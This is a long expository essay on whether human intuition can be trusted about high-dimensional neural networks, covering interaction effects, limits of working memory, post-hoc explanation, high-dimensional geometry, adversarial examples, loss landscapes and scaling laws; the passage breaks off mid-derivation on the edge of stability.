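# Human Intuition About High-Dimensional Learned Systems, and Explanations Made After the Fact in Machine Learning Research

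## What intuition, interaction and explanation mean here

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process has adjusted, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The largest networks contain trillions of these numbers. Designers work largely by trial and error. Someone has a hunch that a change will help, tries it, keeps it if the results improve, and then writes down a reason why it helped. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory, describe current training methods as "discovered largely through trial and error" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such hunches and how much value there is in explanations made after the result is known.

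### The parts of a neural network

A network takes in a list of numbers, which may encode the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. The activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed once the network is in use.

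Training sets the weights, starting from random values. The training program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over. In symbols,

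θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient describes what each weight would do with all the others held still, yet the update moves them all together, so it is a dependable guide only for small steps.

Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can write down the update rule for this procedure and record every weight and activation along the way, while scientists in most fields cannot observe what they study so completely. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of developing a theory to the system's complexity rather than to hidden parts.

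A system is high-dimensional if describing its state takes many numbers, whereas a place on a map takes only two. A network is high-dimensional in its inputs, activations and weights, and an intuition about one of these may not apply to the others. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives figures for all three. The input can be up to 1,048,576 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, with each token drawn from a vocabulary of about 160,000. For every token, the network carries 7,168 activations from layer to layer through 93 layers, or about 667,000 numbers per token. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them to process any one token. Kimi K3 is not unusual in this respect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with the same number of activations per token in each layer, 61 layers and 1.6 trillion weights.

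### Why interaction matters more than size

High-dimensional systems are hard to understand because of interaction, where the effect of one quantity depends on the values of others, rather than because of size alone. A shopping bill with a million items is high-dimensional but easy to understand, because each price adds to the total whatever else is in the basket. Even a tiny network can have interaction. If its output is the input x multiplied by two weights, w₁ and w₂, then with x = 1, raising w₁ from 1 to 2 changes nothing when w₂ = 0 but raises the output by 10 when w₂ = 10, so the effect of w₁ can't be described on its own.

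Language supplies more natural cases. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Blank out "never" and a language model's verdict on the review flips from positive to negative. Methods that give each word a separate score therefore mark "never" and "fails" as words of praise, which they are not; the praise lies in the pair. For two components that can each be present or absent, one can write the interaction exactly. If f is the model's output, it is

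f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

and it equals zero whenever the two effects simply add.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Among n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. A system with 1,000 components, far fewer than Kimi K3 has, contains 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and more than 41 billion groups of four.

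These counts are upper limits, and real networks seem to stay far below them. Kang and colleagues found that a small number of interactions often drives a language model's output, and that most of these involve fewer than five inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that a reconstruction using only the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions closely matched a model's output across all masked versions of an input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) found that large interactions tend to come with smaller ones nested inside them, which makes the large ones easier to search for. It also found interactions inside the model, between attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text), both within a layer and across layers.

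So usually only some of the possible combinations matter, but a person can't necessarily tell which ones. According to Butler, the original SPEX method needs tens of thousands of model runs to find them, and its findings apply to only one input at a time. Someone who just looks at the prompt or the network's design doesn't have a list of the combinations that matter.

### How many variables a person can handle

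Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, measured how many interacting quantities people can reason about at once. The participants were 30 academics used to reading the kind of data in the test. Each problem showed bar graphs of invented data and an incomplete sentence, which the participant had to complete to match the graphs. A two-way problem might ask whether people's preference for fresh cake over frozen is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Each further variable adds another condition that this difference depends on. The researchers chose interactions because they are hard to split into smaller tasks, since a participant who ignores one variable can no longer get the answer.

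Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way problems, and on five-way problems the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the work that quotes them as saying things like "I kept losing information". Halford's group put the limit at four variables. Research on memory points to a similar figure, though remembering items is a different task from relating them. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide variety of data and argued that short-term memory holds three to five items, fewer than the seven George Miller estimated in 1956.

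In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that workers who pass the limit may give up, or may simplify the task by leaving something out and so decide wrongly. The experiment did not test this. If Halford is right, simplifying is the more troubling outcome for research, because a scientist who has silently dropped a variable can still publish an answer.

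Halford and colleagues measured how many variables people can handle at once when the material is unfamiliar and they have no aids. The study covered thirty people and one kind of puzzle, and it doesn't show that nobody can understand a system with more than four variables. The researchers deliberately made the material unfamiliar so that people couldn't use their usual ways around the limit. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) describes two of these ways. People split a long task into steps, so that only the hardest single step has to fit in mind. They also group several variables into one chunk, as a baker treats creaming butter, sugar and egg as a single action. Similarly, velocity is a relation between distance and time, but a driver reads it off a dial as one number. With a pencil, algebra or a computer, a patient student can also work through a five-way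 interaction cell by cell.

Andrews and colleagues describe a drawback of chunking, which is that a driver thinking only of the speedometer reading cannot access the relation between distance and time. A network's loss is a similar reading. It compresses the joint effect of trillions of weights into one number, which can show whether training is going well but not which weights are responsible.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

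Researchers usually use "intuition" to mean a quick judgement reached without explicit calculation, drawing on a mental picture or on experience. Intuition based on experience can avoid Halford's limit on how many interacting variables a person can consider at once. A chess position has far more than four interacting pieces, but a master still sees a promising move immediately by drawing on a stock of patterns, which psychologists have estimated at 50,000 to 100,000.

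Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying intuition, Kahneman documenting its errors and Klein its successes among firefighters and other professionals. They set out to map their disagreement and found rather little of it. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up an answer from memory. The environment must therefore be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not meet the first condition, and their experience helps them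 little.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

None of these people could have told their good intuitions from their bad ones by how confident they felt. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality, so weak, redundant evidence produces strong conviction. They advise judging an intuition by the environment it came from and the person's history of learning there.

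Machine learning meets that standard only in part. An engineer who has tuned hundreds of networks has had quick, numerical feedback hundreds of times on which settings work, and may well have good intuition about them. But a training run doesn't test an explanation unless someone has designed the run so that the explanation could fail. Skill at guessing what works therefore doesn't prove skill at explaining why. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill fractionated expertise. Their example is an auditor who is good at judging accounts receivable but much less good at judging signs of fraud.

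### Working, knowing why, and seeing it coming

Discussions of machine learning often confuse whether a method works, why it works, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Suppose a researcher sorts the training examples so that short sentences come first, and the loss ends up lower. The researcher can test whether the method works by repeating the comparison on other data and with other random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights). Suppose the researcher then explains that the network learned simple patterns first and built on them. This explanation goes beyond the result. If it is true, putting long but simple sentences first should also help, and putting short but difficult ones first should not. Whether the result was foreseeable is a question about people, which the researcher can settle by asking informed colleagues for a forecast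 before the run.

A person can have any of these answers without the others. A method may work for reasons nobody knows, and an experienced researcher may correctly predict that it will work while holding a false theory of why. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) complain in *Position* that much of the field's experimental work aims at better benchmark scores and that experiments aimed at understanding get less credit.

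Until somebody runs the further experiments, the account of simple patterns is a post-hoc narrative, which is an explanation composed after the result is known and not yet tested on anything new. Such a narrative may be true, and it stops being post-hoc when somebody derives a new prediction from it and tests that prediction. Agreement with the original result is very weak evidence for the narrative, because its author constructed it to fit that result. If the loss had gone up, the author could have explained that too, by saying that a network trained on short sentences learns patterns that don't suit long ones.

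Explaining results after the fact is an ordinary part of science. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, distinguish exploratory research, which looks for patterns and generates hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand on data other than those that suggested it. They consider both essential. Exploratory research is good at finding what might work, but it also produces many false positives, which confirmatory research weeds out. A single study may contain both, and there is no sharp line between them.

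Exploratory work is therefore legitimate, and it doesn't need an advance plan. *Preregistration* means publicly recording hypotheses and methods before seeing the data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), on the study of language by computer, exempts exploratory work from it, provided that any pattern found is treated as a hypothesis for a later study. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) likewise allows preliminary experiments for building intuition, as long as the researcher clearly separates them from the tests. The mistake is to present exploration as confirmation, which Lange and colleagues note can happen without any intent to deceive. Herrmann and colleagues think most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but looks confirmatory.

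People can reason about only a few variables at once, and the positions in this debate differ mainly over how to respond to that limit. Some writers hold that intuition about networks is bound to mislead, because people form mental pictures in three dimensions and geometry behaves differently in thousands. Others, including Simon and colleagues, are more hopeful. They expect aggregate quantities such as the loss to follow simple mathematical laws, so that nobody needs to track individual weights. Critics of after-the-fact explanation say that it lets untested ideas pass for knowledge, while its defenders reply that useful inventions have often come before the theory that explains them. Still others would accept an explanation too complex for a person to understand, provided it predicts what the network will do.

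## The case that everyday spatial intuition fails in high dimensions

Researchers have also complained, as the sceptics do, about their own mental pictures formed in three dimensions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that most of us have "poor intuitions for high dimensional spaces". The case rests on a few facts checkable with fairly simple mathematics, and on episodes in which researchers trusted a mental picture and expected the wrong result.

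### Volume, length and angle

Shrinking every length in a solid to 99 per cent multiplies its volume by 0.99 for each dimension. In three dimensions, a ball with 99 per cent of the radius of another therefore has 0.99³, or 97 per cent, of its volume. In 1,000 dimensions, it has 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. Nearly all the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball therefore lies in an outer shell one hundredth of the radius thick, and a point picked at random from the ball is almost never near the centre.

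Lengths become predictable too. Suppose someone builds a random point by drawing each of its n coordinates independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance from the origin is a sum of n independent terms that average 1, and in a long sum the high and low draws largely cancel. The distance therefore comes out close to √n. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, gives the bound

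P(| ‖x‖ − √n | > ε√n) ≤ 2e^(−cnε²)

where ‖x‖ is the distance, ε is the relative error and c is a fixed positive number. In three dimensions the distance typically varies by about 40 per cent of its average. In 500 dimensions it averages about 22.4 and typically varies by 0.7, or 3 per cent.

In many high-dimensional spaces, if a region holds at least half of the probability, then nearly all the rest lies within a short distance of it, whatever the region's shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Levin concludes that distance stops being informative, because a point's farthest neighbour is hardly farther away than its nearest. A method that classifies a new example by looking for similar old ones would then have little information to use. Levin presents this as a feature of high-dimensional space itself, but the derivation needs many roughly independent coordinates, and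 neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

Angles are also unintuitive, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If we take one direction as the first axis, a second direction chosen at random is a list of n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/n, and the first coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. That coordinate is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. When it is near zero, the angle differs from 90 degrees by about the same amount in radians, typically 1/√n. In three dimensions the average difference is about 33 degrees, while at n = 10,000 a typical difference is 0.6 degrees.

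In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, like the three edges that meet in the corner of a room, but when n is large, far more can be nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions is larger than ε in size with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). N random directions form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below e^(nε²/4), the expected number of pairs that exceed this tolerance is below one, and some set of N directions must have no such pairs. With n = 10,000 and a tolerance of 5 degrees (ε = 0.087), N can exceed 170 million. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, it can exceed 10^32. Kimi K3 passes 7,168 activations from layer to layer, which is enough for about 800,000 directions within 5 degrees of perpendicular. A network could therefore in principle carry many more separate signals than it has activations, with slight interference between them.

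### Many small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and made changes too small to notice, after which the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like plain weighted sums, whereas earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to extreme non-linearity.

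If a system adds up 1,000 inputs with weights of plus or minus 1, a change of 0.01 to each input can move the sum by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. This happens when each input with a positive weight rises and each input with a negative weight falls, because every change then raises the sum. In general the shift is εmn, where ε is the change per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, so it grows with n even when ε stays the same. If the signs of the changes are random instead, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by only √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.3. An engineer who tested the system with random noise would therefore miss the larger shift and conclude that the system was safe.

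Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real network by changing every pixel of an image slightly in whichever direction raised the network's loss. On handwritten digits that people could still read, this fooled one network 89.4 per cent of the time. After they trained the network on such examples, the figure fell to 17.9 per cent. As a control, they trained it instead on digits with random noise added, and the attack still succeeded 86 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the type of noise. This is good evidence that the attack works because the small changes are aligned to raise the loss, as the account predicts.

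The linear account is still influential, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the field has no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. Their main objection to linearity is that attacks which take many small steps, recomputing the direction each time, work better than a single step. If a network were linear over that distance, the first direction would already be the best one. Other researchers hold that networks rely on patterns in the data that are predictive but invisible to people, or that the boundaries between classes tilt so that they pass close to the data.

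A rival family of explanations appeals to concentration of measure. If the images of each class were spread smoothly through the space of possible images, then almost every image would lie close to the edge of its class's region, and any classifier at all would have adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked both the assumption and the prediction. They scaled the same photographs to several sizes, which changes the number of inputs but not the subject matter, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. Adversarial examples did become easier to make as the images grew. For a defended network that classified vegetable seeds, the average squared change per pixel needed for a 90 per cent success rate fell more than fivefold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. (The total squared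 change rose about sevenfold, because the larger image has 39 times as many pixels. Whether the attack got "closer" depends on which distance one has in mind.)

The assumption that classes are spread smoothly failed, however. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. They had to add altered copies of each image to make the estimate possible, so the exact volumes are uncertain. But if the volumes are even roughly right, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The theory's prediction came true even though its proof doesn't apply here, and they leave the cause open.

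Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the networks themselves. For each class, they started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network was at least 90 per cent confident of that class, and measured how many directions the resulting images spread across. For a standard network with 3,072 input numbers, the images spread across about 3,060 directions. If the region a network classifies as "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had lower-dimensional regions, though even the best had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and the sampling method may inflate it, because when a network is easy to fool, the search can stop close to the starting noise, which is already high-dimensional.

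### The fear that training gets stuck

Gradient descent moves a network's weights downhill on the loss. It can be pictured as a walker in hilly country who stops at the bottom of the first valley, called a local minimum, even if the loss there is high. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) says that researchers in the field's early days believed such traps made networks hard to train. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (2020), Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who helped develop training methods in the 1980s, recalls that training rarely got trapped, "contrary to the failures predicted by conventional intuition", and that the loss would hardly change for a long time and then drop sharply.

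Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, offered an explanation. At a stationary point the gradient is zero. If the loss curves upward in every direction, the point is a minimum. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, like a mountain pass, the point is a saddle, and moving in a downward direction still lowers the loss. As a rough sketch, suppose a coin toss decided whether the loss curves up or down in each of n independent directions. A stationary point would then be a minimum one time in four when n = 2, but less than one time in 10^30 when n = 100.

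The actual argument uses random matrices instead of coins. The curvatures at a stationary point are the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how the gradient changes with each weight. Dauphin and colleagues borrowed a result from physics about randomly generated functions, in which the distribution of these eigenvalues keeps a semicircular shape but shifts towards negative values as the loss rises. In such functions, stationary points with a high loss are almost all saddles, and the few minima have a loss close to the best possible. Saddles can still make training difficult, because the loss around them can be so flat that gradient descent slows drastically and seems to have found a minimum.

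But a network's loss function comes from its data and design, not from a random draw, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. Stationary points with a higher loss did have more downward directions, but the eigenvalues did not quite follow the semicircle distribution, and many were near zero. The test supported the general pattern in a small network but did not show how far the random model applies to large ones.

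Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, note that theorems rule out poor minima for extremely wide networks under general conditions, while researchers have found whole families of poor minima in networks with few weights to spare. In their own experiments on small networks, they found channels along which the loss falls so slowly that a careless researcher would mistake them for ordinary flat minima. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two units converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative. The difference between two nearly identical units, multiplied by a huge number, approximates a rate of change, so the pair gradually comes to compute something new. The channels ended at losses similar to those of ordinary minima, so they need not harm the result. The hilly landscape doesn't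 suggest such channels, and a researcher who had replaced "training gets stuck in valleys" with "there are only saddles" would have misread them too.

### Solutions that turned out to be connected

In 2018 two groups independently found that paths of low loss can connect separately trained networks. Even researchers who had stopped worrying about bad valleys had pictured good solutions as the bottoms of separate ones. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained image classifiers from different random starting weights. They built a chain of intermediate weight settings between two trained networks, then moved those settings sideways from the chain to lower the loss. The loss along the final chain stayed almost as low as at its ends. The networks at the ends were different solutions, since they shared at most 70 per cent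 of their misclassified images.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend could connect two trained networks while keeping the error low. On the straight line between two networks of the same type, the error reached 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A two-dimensional slice of the loss surface through three trained networks shows three separate basins, because the bent path lies outside that slice. A slice that includes the bend shows two of the basins joined.

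Some of the apparent separation between solutions comes from how the hidden units are numbered. Renumbering a network's hidden units moves it to a different point in the space of weights without changing its behaviour, and Martinelli and colleagues note that flat connections show up more clearly once researchers match corresponding units. The separation also depends on the network's size. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with three hidden units had high barriers between its solutions, and the barriers disappeared as the researchers added units. The picture of separate valleys was therefore roughly right for the tiny network but wrong for the larger ones. It is still a conjecture that all good solutions of a large network form one connected region, since Draxler and colleagues joined only ten solutions for each design.

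### Smooth curves from random steps

To visualize training, researchers often record the weights as they change and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. Plotting the first two components usually gives a smooth, simple curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note on their poster that these two components typically hold over 80 per cent of the variance. Training therefore appears to follow a simple path in a plane, even though it involves millions of weights.

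Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what the same method makes of a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. With many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between any two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them. Chance drops out, and every such walk has almost exactly the same shape. Along the kth component of that shape, the position after t of T steps is proportional to

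cos(πkt/T) / k

so the variance falls off as 1/k². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the kth component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component holds 61 per cent and the second 15 per cent, and a plot of one against the other is a neat parabola. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

A random walk with no goal therefore produces a smooth arc that holds three quarters of the variance, so researchers should compare the variance in their plots with 76 per cent, not with zero. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made this comparison for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, its plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, although the network was plainly learning and ended up classifying 71 per cent of test images correctly. A random-looking plot therefore does not show that a network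 is learning nothing. The one difference was that the first component held more than the 61 per cent expected from a pure random walk, especially towards the end of training. They took this as a sign that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction. Researchers can therefore learn something about training from the excess over the random walk, but almost nothing from the shape of the curve.

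In an ordinary bowl, a marble jostled by random shocks keeps passing near the bottom. The same analysis shows that in a bowl with very many dimensions, the marble settles at a fixed distance from the bottom, where the inward pull balances the outward drift from the random steps, and practically never returns to the bottom. If the pull removes a fraction α of the distance at each step, the marble settles 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths away, or about seven when α is 1 per cent.

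### Which intuitions this counts against

The sceptic's examples show that people who reason from three-dimensional pictures make systematic mistakes. They don't show that people cannot reason well about high dimensions, because in every example somebody found the right answer and others then used it. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fact that small changes add up to design a fast attack and a partial defence. Garipov and colleagues reasoned that if low-loss paths run through every solution, one can move a short way from a trained network and find different ones that are equally good. Combining the predictions of such networks cut a pretrained classifier's error by 0.56 percentage points after only five more passes through the data.

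*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (Levin, 2026) discusses a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 about separating points into two groups with a single flat boundary. According to Cover's formula, such a boundary exists in 1,000 dimensions for about 99 per cent of the ways of dividing 1,900 points in general position, but for fewer than 2 per cent of the ways of dividing 2,100. Hardly anyone would guess that the change is so abrupt, but a student can learn the result in an afternoon.

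High-dimensional geometry is a good place to train intuition by Kahneman and Klein's standard, because it is perfectly regular and a computer can check a guess about random vectors in seconds. Someone who has made enough of these guesses comes to expect two random directions to be nearly perpendicular. Whether a result seems strange also depends on how it is presented. The shift of 10 in the weighted sum seems strange when described as geometry, but not when described as a shopping bill that goes up by ten pounds because a thousand items each went up by a penny.

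Some everyday spatial intuitions still hold in high dimensions. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) tested the intuitive idea that a smooth boundary between two classes should handle new examples better than a jagged one. They used concentration of measure to estimate the size of the boundary in spaces where ordinary distance-based methods break down. For convolutional networks, whose design suits images, smaller boundaries were associated with higher accuracy. For networks without that design, the relation varied from task to task. They conclude that the idea holds when the network's design suits the data. This rule is useful only if one can tell beforehand whether a design suits the data.

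Another reply to the sceptic is that real data often occupy far fewer dimensions than the space around them. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to move around within it, so a curve has intrinsic dimension 1 even if it winds through a room. It can be estimated by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, the second-nearest neighbour is typically 41 per cent farther away than the nearest, while in 20 dimensions it is only 3.5 per cent farther. Using this method, Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural images of a single class have an intrinsic dimension of about 20, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A second measure, based on how variance is spread over directions, gave about 10 for the same images and about 20 for larger images made of 150,528 numbers.

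In 20 dimensions, everyday geometric intuition is inaccurate, but not absurdly so. The inner 99 per cent of a ball's radius still holds 82 per cent of its volume, and the angle between two random directions typically differs from a right angle by about 13 degrees. The reply has limits, however. Small variations may still matter to a classifier, even though the measure based on variance barely reflects them. More importantly, a network gives an answer for every input, including the vast majority that look nothing like the data, and an attacker can use those inputs.

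The geometrical case counts against untrained spatial intuition but not against trained intuition. Even trained intuition has a serious limit, because the theorems describe random vectors, functions and walks, while a network is the product of training on particular data. Lengths are predictable in high dimensions because many independent terms cancel. This cancelling also encourages some researchers to look for simple laws of whole networks, but it works only where the terms are independent enough. For example, a researcher with a trained intuition for concentration of measure would have expected larger images to be easier to attack, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that they are. But the researcher would also have been sure of an explanation that depends on a condition real images do not meet.

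## The case that large networks follow simple aggregate laws

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, too many to follow individually, but its pressure can be calculated from its temperature. The average energy of 100 molecules fluctuates by about 8 per cent, while the average over 10^22 fluctuates by less than one part in a hundred billion, because fast and slow molecules cancel out. Averages therefore become easier to predict as the number of molecules grows. Simon and colleagues expect large neural networks to be similar. They think a theory that follows individual weights is "all but hopeless", and they want a theory of aggregate quantities instead, which they call learning mechanics.

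Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so the weights are less independent than gas molecules. The case for learning mechanics therefore depends on what researchers have measured and derived for networks themselves.

Simon and colleagues say such a theory should start from the update rule, make quantitative predictions that an experiment could contradict, and come with stated limits on where it applies. They ask for accurate predictions of typical behaviour, not guarantees about the worst case. A theory of the average loss, for example, would not predict adversarial examples, which are worst cases.

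Jamie Simon contrasts machine learning with brain science to support the claim that the obstacle is complexity, not hidden information. In an interview published by the AI company Imbue, he says that neuroscientists can write down any model they like but can measure very little of the brain. The claim is right about the network and the update rule, but it is less reassuring about the data. Although researchers can inspect every training example, the paper concedes that nobody has a simple description of the overall structure of natural text or images, and a trained network's behaviour depends on that structure.

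### Solvable models and infinite networks

The paper gives five lines of evidence: small models that have exact solutions, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple laws found by measurement, a theory of training settings, and similarities between networks built and trained differently.

Even a model with interaction can be solvable. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and train it to multiply by a target number s. If both weights start equal and the steps are very small, the overall multiplier a (the product of the two weights) follows

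da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is training time. While a is tiny, the right-hand side is tiny too, so almost nothing happens. Then a grows faster and faster, and levels off at s. Starting from a = 0.001, the network gets halfway to its target after 3.5 units of time if s = 1, but after only 0.46 if s = 10. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that much larger networks of this kind, called deep linear networks because they leave out the nonlinear rule at each unit, can split into independent parts that each behave like this. They learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. The long plateau followed by a sharp drop, which Sejnowski recalled from practice, appears here as a consequence of a one-line equation.

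Infinite networks are also simpler because, with enough units in a layer, a theorist can describe the whole population without tracking each unit, as with a gas. How the network learns depends on how strongly the designer scales down its output. If the factor is 1/√width, where width is the number of units in a layer, the network is in what theorists call the lazy regime. Each weight barely moves during training, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. If the factor is 1/width, the network is in the rich regime, where the weights have to move further and the units come to respond to patterns in the data. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 units learns to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered, while with a large one they hardly moved. The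 loss fell in both cases, so someone who watched only the loss might have missed the difference.

Many theorists believe that real networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. The paper calls this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. It adds that the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained any other way.

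### Scaling laws

One might expect the loss on new examples to depend in some complicated way on every choice a designer makes. Jared Kaplan and others reported in 2020 that, within a family of designs, the loss of a language model follows a power law in each of three quantities: the computation used in training, the amount of data and the number of weights. For computation C, the law is

L(C) = A × C^(−b)

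where A and b are constants found by measurement. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −b.

An invented example shows how people use it. A company trains a small model with 10^18 arithmetic operations and gets a loss of 4.00, then a larger one with 10^19 and gets 3.57. Ten times the computation has multiplied the loss by 0.891, which means b = 0.05. The company now wants to predict the loss of a model trained with 10^23 operations, 10,000 times more than it has ever used. That is five tenfold steps from the first model, so the prediction is 4.00 × 0.891^5, or about 2.25. By the same calculation, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

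The forecast depends on the form of the law. Part of the loss may be irreducible, because nobody can predict every next word in a text. If that part is 1.00, a power law for the remainder passes through the same two measurements but gives a loss of 2.37 at 10^23 operations instead of 2.25. At 10^20 operations the two curves differ by less than 0.02, so a third small run might not be enough to tell which is right.

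The constants are also specific to one training recipe. Researchers fit the line by keeping the design family, data source, training method and test set fixed while increasing model size and the amount of data according to a set rule. Changing any of these may change A, b or both. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict b from the data and the design. Some researchers trace it to the number of dimensions the data occupy, others to the way tasks divide into common and rare skills, and there is evidence that the design and training method matter as well. The paper compares scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them. The comparison is fair, except that training recipes change every few months, which may change the constants.

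### The edge of stability

Researchers can describe scaling laws with a formula but have no agreed explanation for them. They understand more about how gradient descent behaves when its steps seem too large.

Suppose that in one direction the loss is a bowl, ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. A step with learning rate s takes x to (1 − sh)x. If s is 0.01 and the curvature is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up half as far away. If the curvature is 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so the weights land on the opposite side a tenth further out, and after 50 steps they are 117 times as far from the bottom as at the start. The weights diverge whenever the curvature is above 2/s, which here is 200. Under classical theory, an engineer should therefore choose a learning rate that keeps the curvature safely below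 this limit.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three image classifier designs at several learning rates, computing each step from the whole training set. They tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. The sharpness rose to 2/s, where s is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value. According to the classical account, training should have diverged, but the loss kept falling.

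The bowl is a misleading model because its curvature is fixed. In a network, the weights interact, so the curvature h in one direction x depends on the other weights, y. The loss then contains a term ½h(y)x², whose gradient with respect to y is ½x²h′(y). Gradient descent therefore pushes y towards lower curvature, and the push is stronger when the oscillation in x is wider. When h rises above 200, the oscillation grows and drives h back down. The oscillation then shrinks, and h slowly rises again. Alex Damian and colleagues analysed the general case in 2022. It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place. According to Simon and colleagues, there are proofs for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

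Cohen and colleagues went further in 2025 by averaging over the oscillations. Instead of predicting each zigzag, they predicted the smooth path that runs down the middle of them. In the simplest case, with one unstable direction, this path follows

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ²∇S(θ)

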